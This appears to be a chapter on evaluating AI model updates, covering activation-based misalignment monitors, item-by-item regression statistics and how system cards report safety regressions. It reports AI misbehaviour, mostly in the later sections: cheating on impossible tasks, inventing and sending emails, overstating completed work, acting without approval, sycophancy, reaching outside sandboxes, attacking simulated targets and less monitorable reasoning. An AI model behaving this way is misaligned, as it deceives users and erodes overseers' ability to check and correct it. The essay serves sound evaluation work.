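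The two Llama runs had the same position on the dominant axis, so only the other axes could distinguish them, which is a reason to use whitening. But the dominant axis alone identified 81% of the dangerous checkpoints, and whitening would weaken that strong warning sign by discounting the axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the activations in almost the same direction, differing mainly in how far.

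*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In the one model it examines, four unrelated kinds of harmful data share a small set of directions that were present in the activations before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This suggests that a common direction can be part of what makes a model harmful. The result may not apply to Nghiem and colleagues' dominant axis, which also reflects harmless training.

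Nghiem and colleagues whitened their data in one analysis to correct for overlap among their seven trait directions, since that overlap alone could make the readings move together. After this correction, the largest axis still explained between 67% and 98% of the variance within each model. The correction leaves in place the drift shared by different runs, whereas Mahalanobis distance would discount it. They did not test Mahalanobis distance as an alarm, so its miss rate on these checkpoints is unknown. An evaluator who uses it would do better to estimate normal variation from harmless runs only and to report the position on the dominant axis separately.

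### Monitoring along one persona vector

A popular alternative is to monitor a model along a persona vector, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the difference between average activations in two contrasting groups. Developers can also use these vectors to control a model's character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a related direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default role as an assistant, and reports that some conversations push models away from that role.

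Nghiem and colleagues tested a persona vector for "evil", calculated from pairs of evil and helpful replies. With ridge regression, it missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. Using a random forest instead cut false alarms to 8.4% but raised misses to 14.7%. The vector clearly detects misalignment, but neither version came close to the seven-number monitor on both kinds of error at once.

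Tracking a single trait can also delay the warning. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, had an AI judge score Qwen's answers every two steps during fine-tuning. When they trained it on harmful medical data, invented facts became common 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behavior did, so an evaluator tracking only malicious behavior would have noticed the problem late. With flawed mathematics data, invented facts also increased but malicious behavior stayed near zero, so treating invented facts as a sign of coming malice would have raised a false alarm.

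The seven-number monitor gave little advance warning either. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the measured rate crossed 6% in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. Its main benefit is that it doesn't require a model to write answers or a judge to grade them at every checkpoint.

### Where the seven-number monitor fails

The monitor needs access to a model's activations, which outside evaluators of closed models do not have. It also needs calibration runs with known misalignment rates, including some that produced dangerous models. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and then tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

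This makes the 1.8% miss rate look less general. All 217 dangerous checkpoints in the main test came from fine-tuning on bad financial or professional advice, which resembles the medical advice used for calibration. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues left all harmful advice out of the calibration data but kept the reckless sports answers, and the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from advice data. When they also left out the sports answers, it missed 68%.

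The alarm level also did not transfer to full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. The monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints there, compared with 34.8% for the dominant axis with the same type of regressor. Within 10 steps, full fine-tuning had moved the activations about as far as they would go, while under LoRA the drift built up over about 60 steps. A lower alarm level would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues could find that level only by using the test labels.

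Transfer to larger models was unpredictable. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint of Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a Qwen model of the same size. Ridge regression, the simpler combination, missed 34.5% of those 55. Calibrating the random forest on the larger Qwen model's own training runs reduced its misses to 16.4%.

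Using fewer numbers also worked better when training ran longer. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five times as much data and used an alarm based on the position on the dominant axis and the number of training steps. It caught every dangerous checkpoint and raised false alarms on at most 2.8% of any model's harmless checkpoints. When the same type of classifier used all seven readings instead of the axis position, it raised false alarms on 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints. A classifier with more inputs has more opportunities to learn patterns that hold only in its calibration data. But the alarm did need the step count, because the axis position alone raised false alarms on about 69% of the harmless checkpoints.

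Some harmful changes may not show up in measurements of a model's internal activations. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) checked how clearly a model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests, and whether the direction of separation matched the original model's. A version of Llama fine-tuned to be "uncensored" looked normal on both checks but complied with 97% of harmful prompts, so an evaluator who tested its responses to those prompts would have found the problem.

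## What an average hides inside a single behavior: item-by-item regression testing

The score for one dimension is an average over test items, so it too can hide changes. A model's refusal rate can stay at 90% while the model starts answering some harmful requests it used to refuse and refusing others it used to answer. An evaluator can see this only by giving both versions the same items and comparing the results item by item.

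A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. *Churn* is the total number of flips. The average shows only the net change, which is the positive flips minus the negative ones. To calculate the *negative flip rate*, some researchers divide the number of negative flips by the number of all items, and others divide it by the number of items that the old version got right. If the old version got 40% right, the second rate is two and a half times the first.

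### From software to models

Software engineers call it a regression when something that worked before an update stops working. They guard against it by rerunning tests that the old version passed. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* that this is harder with a neural network, because it has no separate functions to test one at a time.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They give the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures that the old one got right, which feels like a step backward to the owner. They also compared two networks that differed only in their random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with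 the other would introduce errors on about 5% of all the images without changing the accuracy.

Xie and colleagues found the same in language models. One update raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but broke 2.8% of the items, eight times the net gain. Retraining the same model with a different random seed broke between 2% and 11% of the items, depending on the task. For more complex language tasks, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that up to three in ten of a new model's errors were on items the old model had got right.

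Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, this cut the rate of negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers still use the rate as a constraint. For example, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many correct answers a model may lose when it learns to decline unanswerable questions.

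### A two-point gain made of 140 changes

Suppose a model's score on 1,000 items rises from 80% to 82%, with 80 positive flips and 60 negative ones. Churn is 14%. The negative flip rate is 6% of all items, or 7.5% of those the old version got right.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the net change could be due to chance. It ignores the 860 items whose result stayed the same, because they don't favor either version. If the two versions are equally good, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and for b positive and c negative flips the statistic

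χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time. Here it is 20²/140, or 2.9, so the gain is not significant. An evaluator could truthfully report no significant change although 140 results had changed. If the same gain had come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, the statistic would be 20.

Suppose that 100 of the items belong to one category, such as questions about drug interactions, and that this category contains 40 of the negative flips and 5 of the positive ones. Its score drops by 35 points, while the score on the other 900 items rises by 6. McNemar's statistic for the category is 35²/45, or 27, far above the Bonferroni cutoff of 7.9 for an evaluator who checks ten categories.

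The evaluator therefore faces the same choice of summary within a dimension as across dimensions. The net change lets gains offset losses, as any average does. Churn, like L2 distance, counts both gains and losses and is above zero even when nothing has changed. The largest change in any category is a max-norm. The evaluator can also set a separate limit for each category.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51% because the June version called almost every number composite, which made it right on nearly all the composite numbers and wrong on nearly all the primes. Random guessing would have given about the same accuracy. A test made up mostly of composite numbers might have shown no decline.

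Churn is not harmful in itself. If the 60 losses were scattered among interchangeable questions, people asking new questions would be slightly better off with the new version, and the average would be the right summary. Negative flips matter more when people repeat the same requests, when they have learned to rely on the old version for particular tasks, or when the losses fall mostly in one category.

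### How many answers change in real updates

Chen and colleagues also gave both versions of each model a US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. These percentages include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they somewhat overstate how many answers switched between right and wrong.

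*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models on six benchmarks. This table shows some of the results, including those for MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and for GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics.

| Update | Benchmark | Score change (points) | Correct answers lost |
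|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) |

The change in the score is a poor guide to how many correct answers were lost. The two Qwen rows show similar gains, but the share of correct answers lost was about eleven times as high on MMLU-Pro. This is probably partly because the models had to answer MMLU-Pro without working through the problems and got fewer than half of them right, so some of their correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

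Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that could predict which items would regress. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence worked fairly well. Among items the old model had got right, it ranked an item that regressed as riskier than one that didn't 82% to 85% of the time. But an operator usually doesn't know which answers the old model would have got right. Across all items, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On harder mathematics and on code, measuring how far the update had shifted the probabilities of the words in an answer often helped, though the best signal varied between updates.

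Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model repaired some negative flips but also undid some positive ones. Only one of the three reported cases showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (three problems) on a 164-problem coding test. Evaluators therefore still need to run the items on both versions and compare the results.

Changing a prompt can have the same effect as changing a model. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the instructions for two smaller OpenAI models. In five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, churn was at least five times the net change. On 49 questions about whether courtroom evidence was hearsay, GPT-4o-mini gained 8 correct answers and lost 9, so its score fell by one question even though more than a third of its results changed. In some runs, the researchers told GPT-5 which items its last edit had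 fixed or broken, which reduced churn from 5.2 to 3.1 of 25 items per round but did not improve scores on new questions.

Mitra and Mahmud also cite Ma, Yang and Kästner, who studied updates to commercial models by using the models to detect toxic text. In 88% of the cases where accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

### How much churn is noise

Many flips are noise, because a model may answer differently when it is asked the same question twice. If a model gets an item right with probability p each time, two independent runs will give different results with probability

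2p(1 − p)

Two independent runs of the same model will disagree 18% of the time on an item the model gets right 90% of the time, and 50% of the time on an item it gets right half the time. A test full of uncertain items will therefore show high churn, meaning many items switch between right and wrong, even if the model hasn't changed.

Evaluators can measure this noise by running the old version twice, as in a null test. Suppose two runs of the old version differ on 70 of the 1,000 items in the example. The new version differed from the old one on 140 items, which is 70 more, a difference of about five standard errors. The evaluator can conclude that the model has changed even though its score has not changed significantly, but cannot tell which of the 140 flips are noise.

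Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of them changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change between versions was real. Kaplan calls these same-version rates the closest published counterpart to the null tests described earlier. The rates may not apply to the medical exam, where the model was asked to reason before answering and had more opportunity to vary. It is therefore harder to say how much of the 27.9% was noise.

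An evaluator can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, as Sheng and Lu did. The flips are then reproducible but can still be trivial, because a tiny change in the model can reverse the order of two answers that are almost equally likely.

Sampling each answer several times gives more information. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, collected ten answers per version to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The analysis borrows an index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's improvement is larger than measurement error:

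index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

An item counts as changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By this standard, 21% of items changed between Llama 3 and 3.1, which differed by 1.6 points overall, and 28% changed between Qwen 2.5 and 3, which differed by 2.8 points.

The standard is too lenient for some items. Cacioli used a single standard error for all the items in a comparison. The many items that a model always got right or always got wrong made that standard error small, so a difference of two answers out of ten was enough to count as a change. If an unchanged model gets an item right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. But most of the Qwen changes were much larger. About 470 items shifted by at least four answers out of ten, while chance would produce fewer than 100 such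 shifts.

For Llama, Cacioli also checked what an evaluator would have seen with one deterministic answer per item. A quarter of the resulting flips (83 of 329) were within the noise. The single answers missed 42% of the items that the index marked as changed, though the lenient standard may inflate this figure.

Noise also affects regression suites, the sets of items that a new version must not get wrong. If an evaluator fills the suite with items that the old version passed once, some of those passes were luck. In the example with 70 flips between identical runs, about 35 of the 800 items in the suite would fail on a second run of the same model. A rule that every item must pass would block every release, which is one reason the release gates discussed earlier allow some failures. The evaluator can reduce the problem by including only items that the old version passes every time in, say,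 ten attempts.

### When a lost item changes the final answer

In a system with several parts, a flip in one part may not affect the result. Many chatbots use a retriever, a program that searches a collection of documents for passages the model should read before answering. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an older keyword search with each of three neural retrievers. All three found relevant passages for more questions, but each failed on some questions where the keyword search had succeeded. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best retriever fixed 1,422 failures and introduced 63 new ones.

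They then gave the passages to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to see whether its answers got worse. Of the 125 to 156 questions that each new retriever broke in a second collection, only 15% to 21% went from a correct answer to a wrong one, mainly because the model had already answered about 80% of them wrongly with the old passages. Where its old answer was right, it almost always became wrong (in 24 of 24, 33 of 35 and 19 of 20 cases for the three retrievers). The low percentage is therefore weak evidence that most retrieval flips are harmless. A model that made better use of the old passages might have lost more correct answers.

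The number of flips also depends on what counts as success. Questions in this collection require facts from more than one passage. The new retrievers lost about 2% of the old successes when finding any relevant passage counted, but between 12% and 17% when they had to find every relevant passage. A lenient definition can therefore hide a regression within a single item.

### Grouping items without inventing patterns

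An evaluator who looks for patterns after seeing the flips will always find some. In the extreme case, the evaluator could group the 60 negative flips into one category, whose score would have fallen from 100% to zero. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 items out of 1,000, so no correction for multiple tests can cover every possible category.

The simplest protection is to fix the categories in advance. Cacioli registered the study's hypotheses beforehand and used four subjects, with 500 questions in each. Llama 3.1 declined in physics and Qwen 3 declined in law, while each improved in the other three subjects. Anyone who chose the new Llama for physics because of its higher average would have gotten worse results. Xie and colleagues similarly used an existing checklist of linguistic phenomena to group items.

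The evaluator still has to correct for the number of categories. Irankhah and Arif compared two retrievers at five settings chosen in advance and used Holm's method, which is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 5% divided by five, the next smallest with 5% divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. On financial questions, one difference had a p-value of 0.035, which would have been significant by itself but was not after correction.

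If the evaluator notices a pattern only after seeing the results, they can test it on new questions, as Kaplan did for self-interest and oversight. They can also set aside half of the items at the start and use them only for confirmation. In the example, the held-out half would contain about 20 of the category's negative flips and two or three of its positive ones. McNemar's statistic would be about 14, still well above the cutoff of 3.8.

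It also helps to read some of the flipped answers, since many flips may have a single cause. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's answers to 50 coding problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues found that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Once they removed the marks, 70% of its answers passed the tests, compared with 52% for the March version. The flips were a nuisance for anyone whose software ran the code automatically, but they did not mean GPT-4 had become worse at programming. McNemar's test would not reveal the shared cause, because it treats each flip as independent evidence.

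Small categories are harder to test. With only a few flips, the evaluator needs an exact version of McNemar's test, which treats the direction of each flip like a coin toss. Five flips in the same direction are not significant at the 5% level, but six are. With a Bonferroni correction for ten categories, nine are needed. A category with ten items will therefore almost never show a significant decline, even if the model has become much worse at it.

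Some items are too important to leave to such a test. Abbas and colleagues compare an assistant that rewrites a note badly with one that takes an unauthorized action on a customer's account. An accuracy score counts each as one error. For a few items that could reveal the second kind of error, an evaluator can run each one many times and test it separately. Suppose the old version refused a dangerous request in all 20 attempts and the new version complies in 6 of 20. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. If the evaluator tested ten such requests and applied a Bonferroni correction, the new version would have to comply with a given request in at least 8 of 20 attempts for the difference to be significant.

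## What the reports on released models show

A summary score can mask a change only if someone has measured that change. If evaluators never test a behavior, the drift vector has no entry for it, and all four rules miss the change. Masking and a missing dimension can both let a worse model pass its review. A better rule can fix masking, but a missing dimension requires a new test. Reports on released models contain examples of both. The best-known example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, mainly involved a missing dimension.

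### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how the update passed its review. OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes to training, which it tests separately and then combines. The changes in this update included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing the user through flattery or agreement).

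OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which run fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with every candidate model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

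The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

No summary rule could have revealed the sycophancy, because no score measured it. An average usually hides a decline because a gain elsewhere offsets it or unchanged dimensions dilute it. Here, the harmful change itself probably improved the A/B test results, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. A larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely.

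There was also some masking, because the favorable numbers outweighed something the testers had noticed. OpenAI's reforms address both problems. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, and it now treats problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. Previously, it used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. The new policy resembles a separate limit for each behavior, but the limits aren't numerical. Reviewers still have to decide how much unease among testers is enough to block a launch, and testers may feel uneasy about many harmless changes in style.

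### How Anthropic's headline score works

Most major models now come with a system card, a long report on how the developer tested the model. Anthropic's cards include an automated audit, in which one AI model places the new model in simulated situations and tries to draw out bad behavior. Another model grades each transcript on dozens of dimensions. The headline score is for a catch-all dimension called "misaligned behavior". The grader scores this dimension directly rather than averaging the others, but Anthropic then averages the scores over thousands of transcripts. A change that appears in only a few kinds of situation can therefore be too diluted to notice in the headline score.

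Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, warns that a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons in a quarter of attempts could get about the same average misuse score as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. For example, a score of 8 in a quarter of transcripts and 0 in the rest averages 2, and so does a score of 2 in every transcript. An appendix to the card therefore charts the frequency and severity of bad behavior separately.

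Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes another source of dilution. The grader scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so it checks a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda. Suppose 41 of the roughly 4,100 investigations give the model an opportunity for some behavior, and the score for that behavior rises by 5 points out of 10 in each. The average then rises by only 0.05. This may not matter much for a narrow dimension, because nearly all the irrelevant transcripts get the lowest score and add little noise. It matters more for the catch-all score, because any kind of misconduct in the other transcripts adds noise.

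### Claude Opus 4.6

In the audit, Opus 4.6's overall level of misaligned behavior was comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Anthropic reported increases in specific areas, including the ability to conceal sabotage and the tendency to act without permission when operating a computer.

The second increase was easy to miss, because closely related behaviors had improved. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, compared with 55% for Opus 4.5. When the models were explicitly told not to cheat, the rates fell to 23% and 35%. Anthropic also tested the models on impossible tasks that involved using ordinary software through a screen. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to exploit flagrant loopholes, such as stray login details, but it improvised more often than earlier models. When it could not find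 an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it did such things even when the system prompt discouraged them. An evaluator who used a single score for "cutting corners on impossible tasks" might have seen no change.

Even when one behavior has its own limit, the result can depend on how the evaluator measures that behavior. Anthropic compared the two models on conversations from live use that users had rated or its safety filters had flagged. In these, Opus 4.6 more often overstated how much of a task it had finished. When both models redid conversations in which older models had misbehaved, Opus 4.6 overstated its work less often. Anthropic had not fully validated either method.

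In a small pilot outside the main audit, the investigator could give the model a computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Opus 4.6 gave some kinds of harmful help there that were rare or absent in text-only tests. The headline score did not cover this kind of test. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the pilot, so measuring the change between versions would not have revealed the problem either.

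### Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks more requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic compares the model with Mythos 5, the previous model in the same line, and with Opus 5, which it had called its most aligned model to date on the audit.

| Behavior of Mythos 5.1 | Compared with Opus 5 | Compared with Mythos 5 |
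|---|---|---|
| Overall misaligned behavior | slightly worse | better |
| Accepting claims of permission it can't verify | worse | similar |
| Acting without required human approval | slightly worse | better |
| Reaching outside its sandbox (isolated test computer) | similar | much better |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | better | better |
| Inventing the contents of files or messages | better | better |
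| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | better | better |
| Honesty under pressure (a separate test) | worse | worse |

The overall score is accurate but not very useful for choosing a model. A company worried about an agent ignoring its instructions would prefer Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5, while one worried about users talking an agent into something harmful would prefer Opus 5. Changing the reference model also reverses the headline result, and Anthropic reports both comparisons in one sentence of its summary.

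Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in the audit, but on MASK it was less honest than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. MASK is a set of 904 prompts that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. When instructed in a system prompt to write that the moon landing was fake, for example, Mythos 5.1 recognized the claim as false, judged the request "low-harm" and complied. A single honesty score combining the two tests could have shown no change.

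A test of factual knowledge gave a similar result. Its score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. People who act on its answers without checking them may be worse off than with Mythos 5.

The clearest sign of a concentrated change is in the responses to harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances, one of the sixteen policy areas tested. If the areas have equal weight, an average fall of 1.67 points means a net loss of about 27 points across them, and illegal substances must account for more than 13 of those points. The rate for disordered eating fell by 1.2 points, and the rate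 for suicide and self-harm did not change. The average therefore showed a decline but understated its size in illegal substances.

This drop may be less serious than it looks, because Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use while giving details meant to make it safer. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 99.5% and Opus 5 scored 98.5%. The update therefore improved results for people using the website but worsened them for developers who used the model without a system prompt.

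An average reported for one model can mostly measure another. Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. In one coding test, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter passed 95% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.8% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall success rate was 9.3%, close to the 9.7% for Fable 5, but it provides almost no information about Fable 5.1's own resistance. The absence of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 doesn't prove that it is more resistant than Fable 5, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

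Anthropic says the audit has little coverage of very long tasks, of several agents working together, and of languages other than English. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught recent incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. A better way of combining the audit's existing scores would not have helped with those incidents.

### GPT-6 Astra

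OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of a broad improvement. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. These are the rates of bad outcomes when the models ran without their usual rules for when to ask for confirmation.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
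| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Disrupting a service | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Every rate fell, so the overall figure doesn't hide a rise in any of them. With the default confirmation rules, the overall rate fell less, from 8.0% to 3.0%.

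OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor grade any misbehavior by severity. Flags at the second-highest severity level, for actions such as deleting data without permission, fell from 73 to 34, and neither model received a flag at the highest level. Less severe flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. Reporting severe and less severe flags separately was important because the less severe ones outnumber the others by more than a hundred to one. If severe flags had doubled to 146, the total number of flags would still have fallen by 29%. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than the other model for searching for credentials.

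The main exception to the improvement was monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behavior than Sol's did, mostly because it is shorter. The size of this decline varied between tests. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in some tests but remained in others. Astra's actions alone revealed somewhat more than Sol's.

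Unlike the other dimensions, monitorability affects how far an evaluator can trust the rest of the results. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor judged misbehavior partly by reading the model's reasoning, so a model that writes down less about its intentions may be flagged less often without behaving any better. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because in several other tests OpenAI checked what the model had actually done. But an average that counts a fall in monitorability as one loss among many gains would understate its importance.

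OpenAI disclosed the decline as the fifth of seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published at launch. In the card, OpenAI explains that Astra's better behavior made it confident enough to release the model anyway. Separate limits for each dimension rule out this kind of trade-off. OpenAI also promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It does not give the limit, so outsiders cannot check whether a later model has crossed it.

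The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem that OpenAI's own tests had not. OpenAI had given Astra extremely difficult hacking exercises with a tempting but off-limits target nearby, and Astra never attacked it. AISI simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often identified the setting as a possible simulation, so it might behave differently in real settings. Still, a score of zero on one test is weak evidence about the result of a slightly different test of the same behavior.

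### Are the headlines too reassuring?

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card for these two Claude models with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It criticizes how Anthropic presented declines in safety. According to Simula, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research in AISI's tests, less effective at blocking prompt injection, and worse at handling self-harm. Anthropic disclosed these declines but, in Simula's words, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide.

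Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models appeared in June, and its executive summary supports part of this criticism. In the paragraph on safeguards, Anthropic says the models generally perform similarly to previous ones, then acknowledges "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm and adds that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with them. The summary therefore discloses the decline in self-harm handling but not its size. It does not mention the AISI result, so Simula's complaint is stronger there. A sevenfold increase could still be small in absolute terms if the original rate was very low.

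Whether Mythos 5 declined in resisting prompt injection depends on which earlier model it is compared with and which test is used. In tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On an outside benchmark, it had the best result of any model so far.

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it is to measure the self-harm problem precisely. It reports the share of long conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model responded appropriately throughout.

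| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not available |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

The system prompt evidently makes a large difference, as Anthropic claimed, but developers who build on the model have to write their own. The differences between models are much less certain. If the margins are 95% intervals, a comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 has a standard error of about 10 points and a minimum detectable drift of about 28 points. A separate limit on this behavior would offer little protection unless it were tested on many more conversations, and a non-inferiority test with a reasonable margin would block almost any release.

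The strongest reply to Simula is that its researchers found these declines in the card itself, which they could not have done if the developer had published only an overall score. Simula also credits Anthropic with providing more information than OpenAI and Google on comparisons between models and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Anthropic states in the summary of the September card that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5 overall and less honest under pressure. But it presents the audit scores as charts, so anyone who wants to apply a different rule has to estimate the numbers from the bars.

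### After release

A system card describes a model at launch, but developers keep adjusting the safeguards around it after launch. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio (2026), reports repeated tests of models from ten developers between October 6 and November 6, 2026. The benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 biology prompts written by experts. Each model gets two scores, the share of hazardous prompts it refuses and the share of benign or borderline prompts it answers.

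Most models barely changed during the month, with two exceptions. Between October 29 and November 5, the share of benign prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. This fits Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false positives in its safety filters. The change in xAI's Grok 4.7 was more worrying, because its refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while it answered slightly more benign ones. SecureBio attributes both changes to filters that block requests before the model answers, so the models themselves may not have changed.

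An evaluator who looked only for the largest change would investigate Opus 5.5 first, although its change was an improvement. A limit on how far refusals of hazardous prompts could fall would flag Grok 4.7 but not Opus 5.5. An average of the two scores would be the most misleading. It would put Grok 4.7 at about 89% in early November and Opus 5.5 at about 78%, although Grok 4.7 failed to refuse about one hazardous prompt in five and Opus 5.5 only about one in a hundred.
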